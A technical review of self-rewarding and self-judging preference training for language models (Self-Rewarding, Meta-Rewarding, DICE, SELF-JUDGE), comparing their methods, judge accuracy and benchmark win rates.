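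The judge-size results are consistent with this objection. Sharma and colleagues compare the judge with whoever wrote the SFT data, and for TL;DR that was Reddit users summarising their own posts. That is a low standard, since Lee and colleagues' raters preferred RLAIF's summaries to the Reddit users' own 79% of the time. Even PaLM 2-XS may recognise a better summary than the typical Reddit user writes, and a stronger judge should then give a larger gain, as it did. So the 82.31% win rate over the SFT model with the XS judge, which was no stronger than the policy, doesn't refute the objection, though it does show that the judge needn't be larger than the policy. To test the objection properly, one would first fine-tune the policy on summaries by PaLM 2-L and then see whether online feedback from PaLM 2-L still helped.

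In Lee and colleagues' frozen-judge experiment, the policy improved even though the judge was the starting policy itself. The improvement therefore can't have come from knowledge that the starting policy lacked.

Sharma and colleagues' experiments also differ from OAIF in a way that probably matters. They used fixed pairs, each with one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, because this gave better results than two answers from the SFT model. When GPT-4 is both teacher and judge, it will presumably prefer its own answer most of the time. Preference training then pushes the policy towards the kind of answer it has already learned to imitate, which probably doesn't help much. Sharma and colleagues say that feedback could beat imitation if the policy's samples included answers better than the teacher's. A policy that keeps improving and keeps sampling is more likely to produce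 such answers.

One of their results counts against the importance of fresh answers. In offline runs, it hardly mattered which model's answers were in the data. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 68.5% when trained on pairs containing Llama 7B's answers, compared with 71.1% when trained on pairs containing its own. Llama 7B had a win rate of 47.6% with Mistral's answers and 45.0% with its own. These gaps are small given standard errors of about 1.7 points. However, one of the two answers in every pair came from the teacher in either case.

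Preference training does not seem to need a stronger judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They used no judge and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. Across 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same SFT checkpoint with answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This raised its average over eight benchmarks by 0.4 points, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered the average by 1.2 and training with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7.

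## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the model scores its own answers between rounds of DPO

In OAIF the judge stays the same however much the policy improves. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which came out of Meta and New York University a month before OAIF, uses one model to both write and judge answers, so that the judge can improve too. The model writes several answers, grades them and trains on the result with DPO. The newly trained model then does the writing and grading in the next round. If grading is a task that a better assistant does better, each round should produce better labels than the last.

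### One round of the loop

The starting point is Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues trained it on two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human-ranked answers. One dataset has 3,200 top-ranked answers to imitate. The other has 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, an answer, a short written assessment and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has rankings but no written assessments, so they had a fine-tuned model write some and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Fine-tuning on both datasets gives the first model, $M_1$. A round of self-training then goes as follows:

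1. A language model reads eight example prompts and writes new ones.
2. $M_1$ writes four answers to each new prompt.
3. $M_1$ grades each answer separately. The rubric adds up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a brief justification before the score. It grades every answer three times, and the average counts.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. If the two averages are equal, the prompt drops out.
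5. DPO trains $M_1$ on these pairs, which gives $M_2$.

$M_2$ then writes and grades answers in the same way, and its pairs train $M_3$. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942, far fewer than an OAIF run uses. The training is semi-online. The same copy of the policy writes and grades each batch, so the judge changes once per round.

Despite its name, the loop relied partly on other models. In the main runs, a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts to save time, although in principle the trained model writes them too. In a small test, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ could all write usable prompts, but $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to carry on and answer them. To help decide when to stop training, Yuan and colleagues had Claude 2 compare the latest checkpoint's answers with the previous one's every 200 steps.

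### Grades instead of comparisons

The model grades each answer separately, and preference pairs are then formed by comparing the grades. This rules out position bias, but ties are common. Each grade is the average of three whole-number scores between 0 and 5, so it can take only 16 values, and a model that hasn't learned to grade uses very few of them. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging examples, the scores mostly converged to 4, and the first round produced 541 usable pairs instead of 3,964.

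The wording of the rubric also matters a lot. A model trained only on the instruction data ordered 65.1% of answer pairs the same way humans did when it used the additive rubric, but only 26.6% when the rubric described five levels of quality and asked for the best match.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO* (short for implicit preference optimisation, and unrelated to the IPO loss), tested the additive rubric on ready-made chat models. They used RewardBench, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the better answer a higher score only 32% of the time, and models often gave both answers the same score. Garg and colleagues then asked the model whether each answer was acceptable and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, which raised accuracy to 69%. Probabilities vary continuously, so they almost never tie, but the finer scale may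 not explain the whole difference because Garg and colleagues had also chosen the best prompt for each type of question.

Grading answers doesn't necessarily take fewer judgements than comparing them. Grading four answers three times each takes 12 judgements, and so does comparing all six pairs in both orders. Other systems, including SELF-JUDGE and Online Self-Preferring models, judge answers in pairs.

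### Results of the first system

| | Instruction data only | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs ordered as humans ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The table covers two rounds of DPO, over which the win rate doubled. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include $M_1$, the model before any self-training. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, $M_3$ beat $M_2$ on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%.

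Answers also became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates don't control for length. Such win rates favour long answers, so length could explain a large part of the gain, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also judged answers to 50 prompts blind, and the later models again did better, but people like long answers too. A 2024 rerun of the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, described below, provides better evidence because it kept answers at about 2,000 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5% over four rounds, so self-rewarding does seem to improve answers and not just lengthen them.

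The evidence that the *judge* improves is much weaker. Training on judging examples, which rely on human rankings, raised judging accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-training then added three points. The test set has about 190 prompts with roughly three answers each, which gives about 500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly two points. In the Llama-3 rerun, agreement with human rankings fell from 63.2% to 61.5% over four rounds.

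Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and scores on some general benchmarks fell. Between $M_1$ and $M_3$, accuracy dropped from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K (school maths problems) and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge (science questions). Yuan and colleagues concluded that their training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in maths by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

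The losing answers were essential to the improvement. Yuan and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training on 11,254 of the model's own answers that had received a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues' DPO pairs don't train the model to grade. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adds pairs that do. The model still grades its answers one at a time, but it now also compares pairs of its own judgements, a role that Wu and colleagues call the meta-judge.

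The method starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trains it on the judging examples. In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and grades every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the method picks the answer whose 11 grades vary most, because that is where its grading is least certain. The model then compares up to 55 pairs of its written judgements of that answer, each pair in both orders, and decides which judgement applied the rubric more accurately. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into a score for each judgement, and the best and worst judgements form a preference pair. DPO trains on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements together.

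Wu and colleagues also changed how the method picks answers, to stop them from getting longer. The winner is the shortest answer with a score close to the top, and the loser is the longest answer with a score close to the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets how close. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, the winner is chosen from answers scoring at least 4.2 and the loser from those scoring at most 3.8. They applied the same length control to an ordinary self-rewarding baseline, which makes the comparison much fairer.

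| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate* | | | | | |
| Self-Rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| *Judge's agreement with human rankings* | | | | | |
| Self-Rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

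The results only partly support Wu and colleagues' claim that Meta-Rewarding's final four-point lead over the baseline shows that training the judge helps. The two methods were practically level after three rounds, and the lead appeared in round 4, although Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2. By the end, the trained judge agreed with people no more often than it had at the start, though slightly more often than the baseline's judge, which had got worse. On Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the baseline at 27.3%, with confidence intervals of about two points either way.

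They stopped training the judge because the meta-judge had become biased. Before training, when two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time. After one round, it did so 98% of the time. It also chose whichever judgement came first 68% of the time, up from 44%. Training on these choices with DPO taught the judge to score more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. That left little room at the top of the scale to distinguish a good answer from a very good one. The model also started to give scores such as 4.75, against its instructions, which restored some of the lost detail.

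### When winners and losers grow alike

Grades can also bunch together because the answers themselves become similar in quality. As a model improves, so does the worst of its seven answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from every round, which kept the standard fixed while the model's own judging changed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

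This matters because a DPO step pushes the policy towards the winner and away from the loser, and the two pushes almost cancel when the answers are near-paraphrases. Wang and colleagues prove that the combined push is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so it shrinks to zero as those representations converge. Close pairs are also harder to judge, so their labels are probably less reliable.

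In Wang and colleagues' baseline, ordinary self-rewarding raised Llama-3.1-8B's AlpacaEval win rate from 6.0% to 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% in successive rounds. Progress slowed but didn't stop, so the baseline doesn't show the collapse of training they describe, at least within four rounds.

Their remedy takes the two answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

- **Past model.** The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all of them. The winner is the current model's best answer. The loser is the original model's worst, unless the current model has written something even worse. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
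- **Future model.** The temporary model writes seven more answers, and the current model grades them. If the best one beats the existing winner, it takes its place. DPO then starts again from the current model, using the improved pairs.

Each round therefore needs two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With their method, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding, and a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had a larger length-controlled gain, from 21.5% to 34.0%. The gain was smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, which is as large as the model in the original experiment, at 38.7% compared with 35.6%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.4% with both methods.

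Most of the gain comes from the past model. Using it without the future model for four rounds gave Llama-3.1-8B 25.7% with length control, compared with 27.9% using both. In the first round the past and current models are the same, so the change should make little difference, and the results were close (14.4% against 13.3%). The lead grew from the second round, as expected from Wang and colleagues' explanation.

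This result suggests that fresher answers are not always better. A rejected answer from the original model is off-policy, and the current policy may seldom write anything so bad. The clearer contrast between chosen and rejected answers seems to have mattered more than freshness. The pairs resemble Geng and colleagues' pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, except that here the weaker model is an earlier version of the policy.

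Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate off-the-shelf judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the policy judging itself. The 13-billion-parameter version was a somewhat better judge. It raised ordinary self-rewarding's win rate from 19.7% to 28.9% and its best Arena-Hard score from 9.4% to 13.8%, although the length-controlled win rate rose only from 19.9% to 21.4%.

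### A reward without a judging prompt

A model that has been through DPO can rank answers without reading a rubric. It can use the reward formula from the derivation of DPO, leaving out the constant:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This *implicit reward* measures how much more probable preference training has made an answer. If training raised one answer's log-probability by 12 and another's by 5, the first ranks higher, even if the second is still more probable. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to label new pairs in a method called DICE. DICE samples 16 answers to each prompt from the policy, ranks them by the log-ratio, and pairs the best with the worst for another round of DPO. In the next round, the newly trained policy becomes $\pi$ and the previous one becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

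It isn't obvious that this should help, because the labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Suppose the first DPO run had worked perfectly, giving $\pi^{(0)} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Another perfect round with the same reward and $\pi^{(0)}$ as the new reference would give

$$\pi^{(1)} \propto \pi^{(0)}\exp\Big(\frac{r}{\beta}\Big) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\Big(\frac{2r}{\beta}\Big)$$

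The original training would have reached this policy with half the $\beta$, so in the ideal case the new round repeats the previous step. Real DPO is far from ideal because it trains only on comparisons between answers in its dataset. A new round applies what the model learned from those comparisons to the answers it writes now, and the benefit probably comes from this.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop with a simpler reward, the log-probability $\log \pi(y|x)$. By the same formula, each round raises every answer's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales, which shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. That can help a model whose best answers are already among its most probable ones. Yuan and colleagues used a rubric score as the reward instead, so the analysis doesn't directly explain their results.

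Chen and colleagues added two corrections. The raw log-ratio favoured long answers, with winners averaging 1,031 characters more than losers, so they subtracted a penalty proportional to length and tuned it until the average length difference was close to zero. They also mixed in some of the original preference pairs, in case the model drifted too far while training on its own labels. Both starting models, a Llama-3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from GPT-4. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

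| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, log-ratio | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted self-judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, more DPO on stored pairs | 18.2% | 22.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Zephyr-7B, log-ratio | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted self-judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, more DPO on stored pairs | 12.7% | 13.4% | 4.6% | – |

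The log-ratio clearly beat the prompted self-judge over two rounds. Chen and colleagues had tuned their settings on AlpacaEval, but with the same settings the Llama model also improved from 22.3% to 39.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.0% using the prompted self-judge. That judge used Yuan and colleagues' rubric without their judging examples, so it was probably a weaker judge than $M_1$.

Much of the advantage depended on the length penalty. With neither the penalty nor the stored pairs, Zephyr reached 13.3% in the first round, below the prompted judge's 15.4%. With the penalty alone, it reached 18.9%. The stored pairs mattered less, and for Llama they added only 0.6 points.

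The implicit reward was also fairly good at judging the model's own answers. On 500 pairs written by Zephyr, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, while a conventional reward model trained from the same SFT model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time. However, training on GPT-4's labels should lead to agreement with a GPT model, and Chen and colleagues didn't test agreement with people.

The new pairs also helped with other losses. One round of IPO on the new pairs brought Zephyr to 18.5%, compared with 14.8% for IPO on the stored pairs.

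In the third round, the log-ratio lost most of its gains on both models. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round is partly to blame. The formula above suggests another possible cause. If each round pushes the policy further in the direction set by the original labels, the policy will eventually go too far, and a judge derived from it can't independently detect the error. The CREAM method tries to prevent this kind of failure by checking whether successive versions of the model rank the answers consistently.

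## SELF-JUDGE: one model trained both to answer and to pick the better of two answers

Self-rewarding models write a justification before every grade. That is slow, so they grade a large batch of answers and then train on it for a while. A model that could give its verdict in a single token could judge its own answers at every training step. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, built a system of this kind, called SELF-JUDGE, at Yonsei University and the South Korean company NAVER. It appeared in February 2024, the same month as OAIF. (Its first author, Sangkyu Lee, is not the Lee who led the Google work on RLAIF.)

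### Learning to answer and to judge together

SELF-JUDGE starts from a dataset of preference pairs and turns each pair into two kinds of training example. One is the prompt followed by the winning answer, as in ordinary SFT. The other is a question about the pair. It shows the conversation and two replies labelled A and B, asks which assistant is more helpful, harmless and honest, and has as its target a stock sentence ending in the right letter. Fine-tuning on the mixture, which Lee and colleagues call judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning (JSFT), minimises the usual next-token loss on both:

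$$-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log \pi\big(J \mid C(x, y_1, y_2)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the filled-in question and $J$ is the correct letter. Every comparison appears in both orders, so a model can't do well by always choosing A.

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B as the base model and the helpfulness half of the Anthropic dialogues (HH-Helpful) as data, with 43,835 pairs to judge and 65,842 answers to imitate. The extra answers came from a later batch of dialogues, written by a model that had already had preference training. Adding them raised Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval win rate after JSFT from 5.78% to 20.26%.

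Learning to answer also seems to make a model a better judge. A model trained only on the judging questions matched the human label on 66.49% of test pairs, about the same as a conventional reward model (66.11%). Training it on the winning answers from the same pairs as well raised its accuracy to 68.32%. The benefit may grow with model size. When Lee and colleagues included the extra answers, JSFT raised accuracy by 1.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.3 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

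### One training step

After JSFT there are two copies of the model. One is the policy. The other stays frozen and serves both as the reference model in the DPO loss and as the judge. DPO needs a reference model in memory anyway, so the judge takes up no extra room. Each step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes two answers to a prompt from the preference dataset.
2. The frozen copy reads the judging question twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and gives a probability for each letter.
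3. Each answer's two probabilities are averaged, and the answer with the higher average becomes the winner.
4. The policy takes a DPO step on the pair, with $\beta = 0.1$.

A run on HH-Helpful makes three passes over the prompts, 64 at a time, for a total of about 131,500 pairs. This is less than a tenth as many as in an OAIF run. Lee and colleagues used DPO throughout, although their released code also supports the IPO loss and SLiC's hinge loss.

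Suppose the frozen copy gives one answer a 0.7 probability of being better when it appears as A, and 0.4 when it appears as B. The average is 0.55, so this answer wins even though it lost one of the two comparisons. Under Zheng and colleagues' stricter rule, this would be a tie.

DPO then treats this pair the same as one with an average of 0.99, because the hard label records only which answer won. If 0.55 is accurate, such labels are wrong 45% of the time. By the same $2p-1$ calculation as for the OAIF judges, these pairs push the policy in the right direction only a tenth as strongly, on average, as pairs with perfectly reliable labels. A soft label would preserve the 0.55.

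### Results on HH-Helpful

Lee and colleagues compared SELF-JUDGE with five other ways of using preferences: DPO, RLHF, RSO, ReST and RAFT. RSO runs DPO on answers from the SFT model, with the JSFT model as a separate judge. ReST and RAFT fine-tune a model on those of its own answers that a reward model scores highly.

| Method | Online | Model copies in memory | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | MT-Bench |
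|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | 1 | 24.75% | 50.00% | 4.63 |
| DPO | no | 2 | 35.14% | 60.63% | 4.73 |
| RSO | no | 2 | 34.27% | 64.38% | 4.42 |
| ReST | no | 1 | 27.43% | 55.00% | 4.53 |
| RAFT | no | 1 | 32.50% | 59.38% | 4.43 |
| RLHF | yes | 3 | 33.46% | 53.75% | 4.29 |
| SELF-JUDGE | yes | 2 | 44.88% | 76.25% | 4.80 |

GPT-4 was the evaluator on all three benchmarks. The AlpacaEval results use an early version of the benchmark, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline, so the win rates aren't comparable with those of the self-rewarding models. VicunaEval has 80 questions and uses the SFT model as its baseline, which is why SFT scores exactly 50%.

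SELF-JUDGE's ten-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is too large to be due to chance, since a win rate over 805 questions has a standard error of less than two points. Its lead of 0.07 on MT-Bench means very little. RLHF also trains on fresh answers, yet it scored below offline DPO on every benchmark, so training on fresh answers isn't enough to beat DPO. RLHF may have done badly because PPO is sensitive to its settings, and Lee and colleagues didn't tune the settings for any method.

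These win rates don't correct for length, which may have helped SELF-JUDGE. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks for the name of Chris Tucker's first movie. The DPO model names *Friday* and adds two short sentences. The SELF-JUDGE model also names *Friday* but writes about 120 words, four times as many as the DPO model, and describes *Rush Hour*, an action comedy, as a drama. Lee and colleagues present the longer answer as richer in information. This is only one example, but it shows the same tendency towards length as OAIF and the first self-rewarding model.

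### The same starting model with different answers

The DPO and SELF-JUDGE runs in the table started from different models. This difference probably didn't favour SELF-JUDGE, because its starting model had the lower AlpacaEval score (20.26% against 24.75%). Lee and colleagues also made a comparison in which every run started from the same JSFT model.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | VicunaEval | MT-Bench |
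|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs from the dataset ("offline") | 28.57% | 58.75% | 4.68 |
| Answers from the starting model ("off-policy") | 32.03% | 64.38% | 4.59 |
| Fresh answers from the current policy ("on-policy") | 44.88% | 76.25% | 4.80 |

The offline and on-policy runs differ in both answers and labels, because people labelled the stored pairs used offline. Comparing the off-policy and on-policy runs is more informative, since the JSFT model judges the answers in both and they differ mainly in whether the answers come from the starting model or the current one. Replacing the stored pairs with the starting model's own answers added 3.5 points on AlpacaEval, and sampling new answers from the model as it trained added another 12.9.

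This is stronger evidence for online training than the main OAIF results, where the labels also came from a different judge. It may still overstate the effect. The online run trains on new pairs in each pass over the prompts, while an offline run trains on the same pairs three times. Lee and colleagues also evaluated the last checkpoint of every run, whereas Guo and colleagues chose the best one. If the offline runs peaked early, as offline DPO did on TL;DR, their final scores would understate their best performance.

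### UltraFeedback, where the lead nearly disappears

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers from four language models to each prompt. They labelled the answer with the higher average rating as better and broke ties by choosing the longer one, which builds a small preference for length into the labels.

| | SELF-JUDGE | DPO | RSO | RLHF | SFT |
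|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.75% | 80.25% | 77.67% | 71.68% | 68.99% |
| MT-Bench | 6.00 | 5.74 | 5.69 | 5.40 | 5.08 |

SELF-JUDGE's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval fell from almost ten points to half a point, or about four questions out of 805. Its lead on MT-Bench grew to 0.26, but MT-Bench is the noisier benchmark. The results on this dataset are therefore only weak evidence that self-judging beats offline DPO.

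Lee and colleagues didn't investigate why the two datasets gave such different results, so any explanation is conjecture. The difference may arise because UltraFeedback's stored answers are much better. Imitating them gave a win rate of 69%, compared with 25% for HH-Helpful, and a policy has less to gain from its own attempts if the dataset already contains better ones.

The source of the labels may matter too. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also scored the benchmarks. Offline DPO therefore learned the evaluator's preferences directly, while SELF-JUDGE learned them through a 7-billion-parameter judge that agreed with GPT-4 on about 80% of pairs. People labelled HH-Helpful, so offline DPO didn't have this advantage there.

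A worse judge is an unlikely explanation, because the judge was more accurate on UltraFeedback than on HH-Helpful. The models also still had room to improve, since letting the same kind of model choose among several answers later raised its win rate to 88%.

### Why the judge's probability makes a poor reward

SELF-JUDGE uses the judge's probabilities only to pick a winner. Lee and colleagues also tried using them directly as the reward in PPO. The judge compared each new answer with the winning answer from the dataset, and the reward was the probability that the new answer was better. (They had first tried comparing it with a blank answer, but then the reward was always close to 1.)

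When three versions of the judge supplied the reward, the trained policy's win rates on AlpacaEval were 26.18%, 29.63% and 28.46%, compared with 33.46% with a conventional reward model. All three judges were at least as accurate as the reward model on test pairs, but their probabilities were less useful for training.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the probability the judge gives a letter isn't a Bradley-Terry score. Even an ideal judge would output $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y_w))$, which is nearly flat when one answer is much better than the other. If a policy's answers improved from 5 points below the stored winner to 3 points below, a reward model would raise their score by 2, but the probability would rise only from 0.007 to 0.047. This can't be the whole problem, because IPO also maximises a probability of winning. The judge's probabilities may also have been badly calibrated, so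 that answers given a 70% chance of being better weren't better 70% of the time.

PPO adds another difficulty. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) points out that the reward depends on a stored answer that isn't part of the policy's input. The value function must either predict the reward without the answer the judge will use for comparison, or take that answer as input and no longer match the policy.

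In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when they trained a conventional reward model and a pairwise judge on the same preferences. The judge was much better at ranking answers, but lost most of its advantage when its probabilities were used as rewards. When a judge reasons first, the probability of the letter giving the verdict also often fails to separate close calls from easy ones. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare several of the policy's answers with one another, and rewarded each answer by the number of comparisons it won. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

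Their judge was a separate model, but a similar method works with a self-judge. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one to train models to fix bugs in real software. Automated tests give a reward of 1 to an attempt that passes and 0 to one that fails, so if every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from that task. Wu and colleagues had the current policy compare pairs of failed attempts and pick the one in each pair that made more progress. They then used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn these verdicts into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15.

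With Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, from 31.0% to 33.2%. Random bonuses and penalties in the same range gave 30.9%, so the improvement depended on the verdicts. However, the self-judge was given a correct solution to each training problem, which the policy didn't have when attempting it.

Another option is to train the judge to give calibrated probabilities, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) does. The paper notes that earlier work used a judge's probabilities as rewards without measuring their calibration on the policy's own answers during training.

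### A frozen judge or a moving one

The policy starts as a copy of the judge, so it can also do the judging. Lee and colleagues tried this on HH-Helpful. Using the current policy as the judge gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 42.38% and an MT-Bench score of 4.67, compared with 44.88% and 4.80 using the frozen judge.

Both are far above the starting model's 20.26% and 4.19, so most of the gain doesn't depend on whether the judge is frozen. A difference of 2.5 points between single training runs is weak evidence that freezing is better, but it does suggest that the moving judge didn't improve enough to be worth using. In a separate experiment on UltraFeedback, Lee and colleagues repeated the whole procedure several times, each time starting from the previously trained policy. The answers improved by less each time, while judging accuracy stayed about the same.

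Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, found a clearer difference in the opposite direction. In their system, one copy of a model invents tasks, another learns to solve them, and a judge scores the solutions. With Qwen3-4B, a version with a frozen judge matched one with an updated judge for three rounds, then stopped improving. The version with the updated judge kept improving for all ten rounds and finished 4.4 points ahead on open-ended tasks and 1.7 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers.

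The two results are compatible, because the judges changed in different ways. Lee and colleagues' moving judge got no further training in judging and changed only because the policy was learning to write better answers. Chu and colleagues' judge was a separate reward model, which they trained on pairs labelled according to how the answers were written. For example, an answer assembled from solutions to easier subproblems counted as better than one written in a single attempt. This assumption was often wrong early in training, and in the first round Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time. A judge may need new information, such as these labels, to improve, and Lee and colleagues' moving judge had none.

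Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, gives its judge new information in another way. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to judge from preference data during SFT, much as in JSFT. During reinforcement learning, it ranks its own answers by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics, and it continues to train as a judge on fresh answers to problems with checkable solutions. K2's benchmark scores reflect its entire training process, so they don't show how much the self-judging contributed. But the approach has spread beyond small research models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that DeepSeek-V4 also uses the policy itself as a rubric-guided judge in place of a conventional reward model.

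### Judging by principles, with reasons

UltraFeedback rates answers separately on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and includes GPT-4's written explanation for each rating. Lee and colleagues used this data to train two more elaborate judges. One compares two answers on each of these four principles and picks the answer that wins on more of them. If the principles split evenly, it picks the answer with the higher average probability. The other judge also learns to write GPT-4's explanations.

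| | Accuracy as judge | AlpacaEval win rate as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.9% | – |
| Overall verdict only | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| Verdict for each principle | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| Verdict for each principle, with reasons | 84.0% | 65.7% |

In the training examples, the reasons come after the letter naming the better answer, so the model doesn't reason before choosing. Learning to explain its verdicts still seems to make them more accurate, and because the model can stop after the letter, each verdict takes little compute. Judging by principle requires more verdicts. Comparing a pair on four principles, with the answers in both orders, takes eight.

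Some of the improvement may come from having more judging examples. Lee and colleagues split the examples by principle, which raised their number from about 57,000 to 203,000. This increase would also explain why the model got worse at answering, since a larger share of its training went to judging. Adding reasons to the judgements recovered most of the loss, perhaps because writing an explanation is more like ordinary answering than picking a letter is.

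Training a model to judge can also improve its answers. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. On programming problems, this improved the accuracy of its first attempts by up to 8.7% compared with training it only to solve problems. The pairs came from the current model, so as its answers changed, it practised judging the new ones.

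More accurate judging didn't clearly improve SELF-JUDGE's training. After self-training, the version that judged with principles and reasons had a win rate of 79.98% on AlpacaEval and scored 6.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 80.75% and 6.00 for the plain version. The comparison is hard to interpret because the version with principles and reasons started from a slightly weaker policy. The better judge was much more useful after training, when it was used to choose among finished answers.

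### Choosing among sixteen answers by tournament

A trained SELF-JUDGE model can write several answers to a user's question and pick the best one itself. Judging every pair of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. Lee and colleagues instead use a knockout tournament, which takes only 15.

| | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaEval* | | |
| Overall verdict only | 80.75% | 84.47% |
| Principles and reasons | 79.98% | 88.39% |
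| *MT-Bench* | | |
| Overall verdict only | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| Principles and reasons | 6.12 | 6.14 |

The judge with principles and reasons gained 8.4 points on AlpacaEval, more than twice as much as the plain judge. It also chose shorter and less repetitive answers. For example, when a user asked for the parties to a recording contract, the plain judge picked an answer that listed both parties twice, while the other judge picked one that listed them once and added a sentence about how the contract refers to them. The gains on MT-Bench were tiny, partly because some of its questions require the model to give its single most likely answer, so the judge has no other answers to compare.

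Comparing the 88.39% with DPO's 80.25% isn't fair, because the DPO model had only one attempt. It could also write 16 answers and use a reward model to pick the best, but it would need that extra model.

A knockout tournament can eliminate the best answer. If the judge were right in 84% of matches, the best of 16 answers would survive all four rounds about half the time ($0.84^4 \approx 0.50$). This may matter less than it seems, because an answer that beats the best one will often be good too. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which also uses knockouts, found that losing a strong answer early was rarely a problem.

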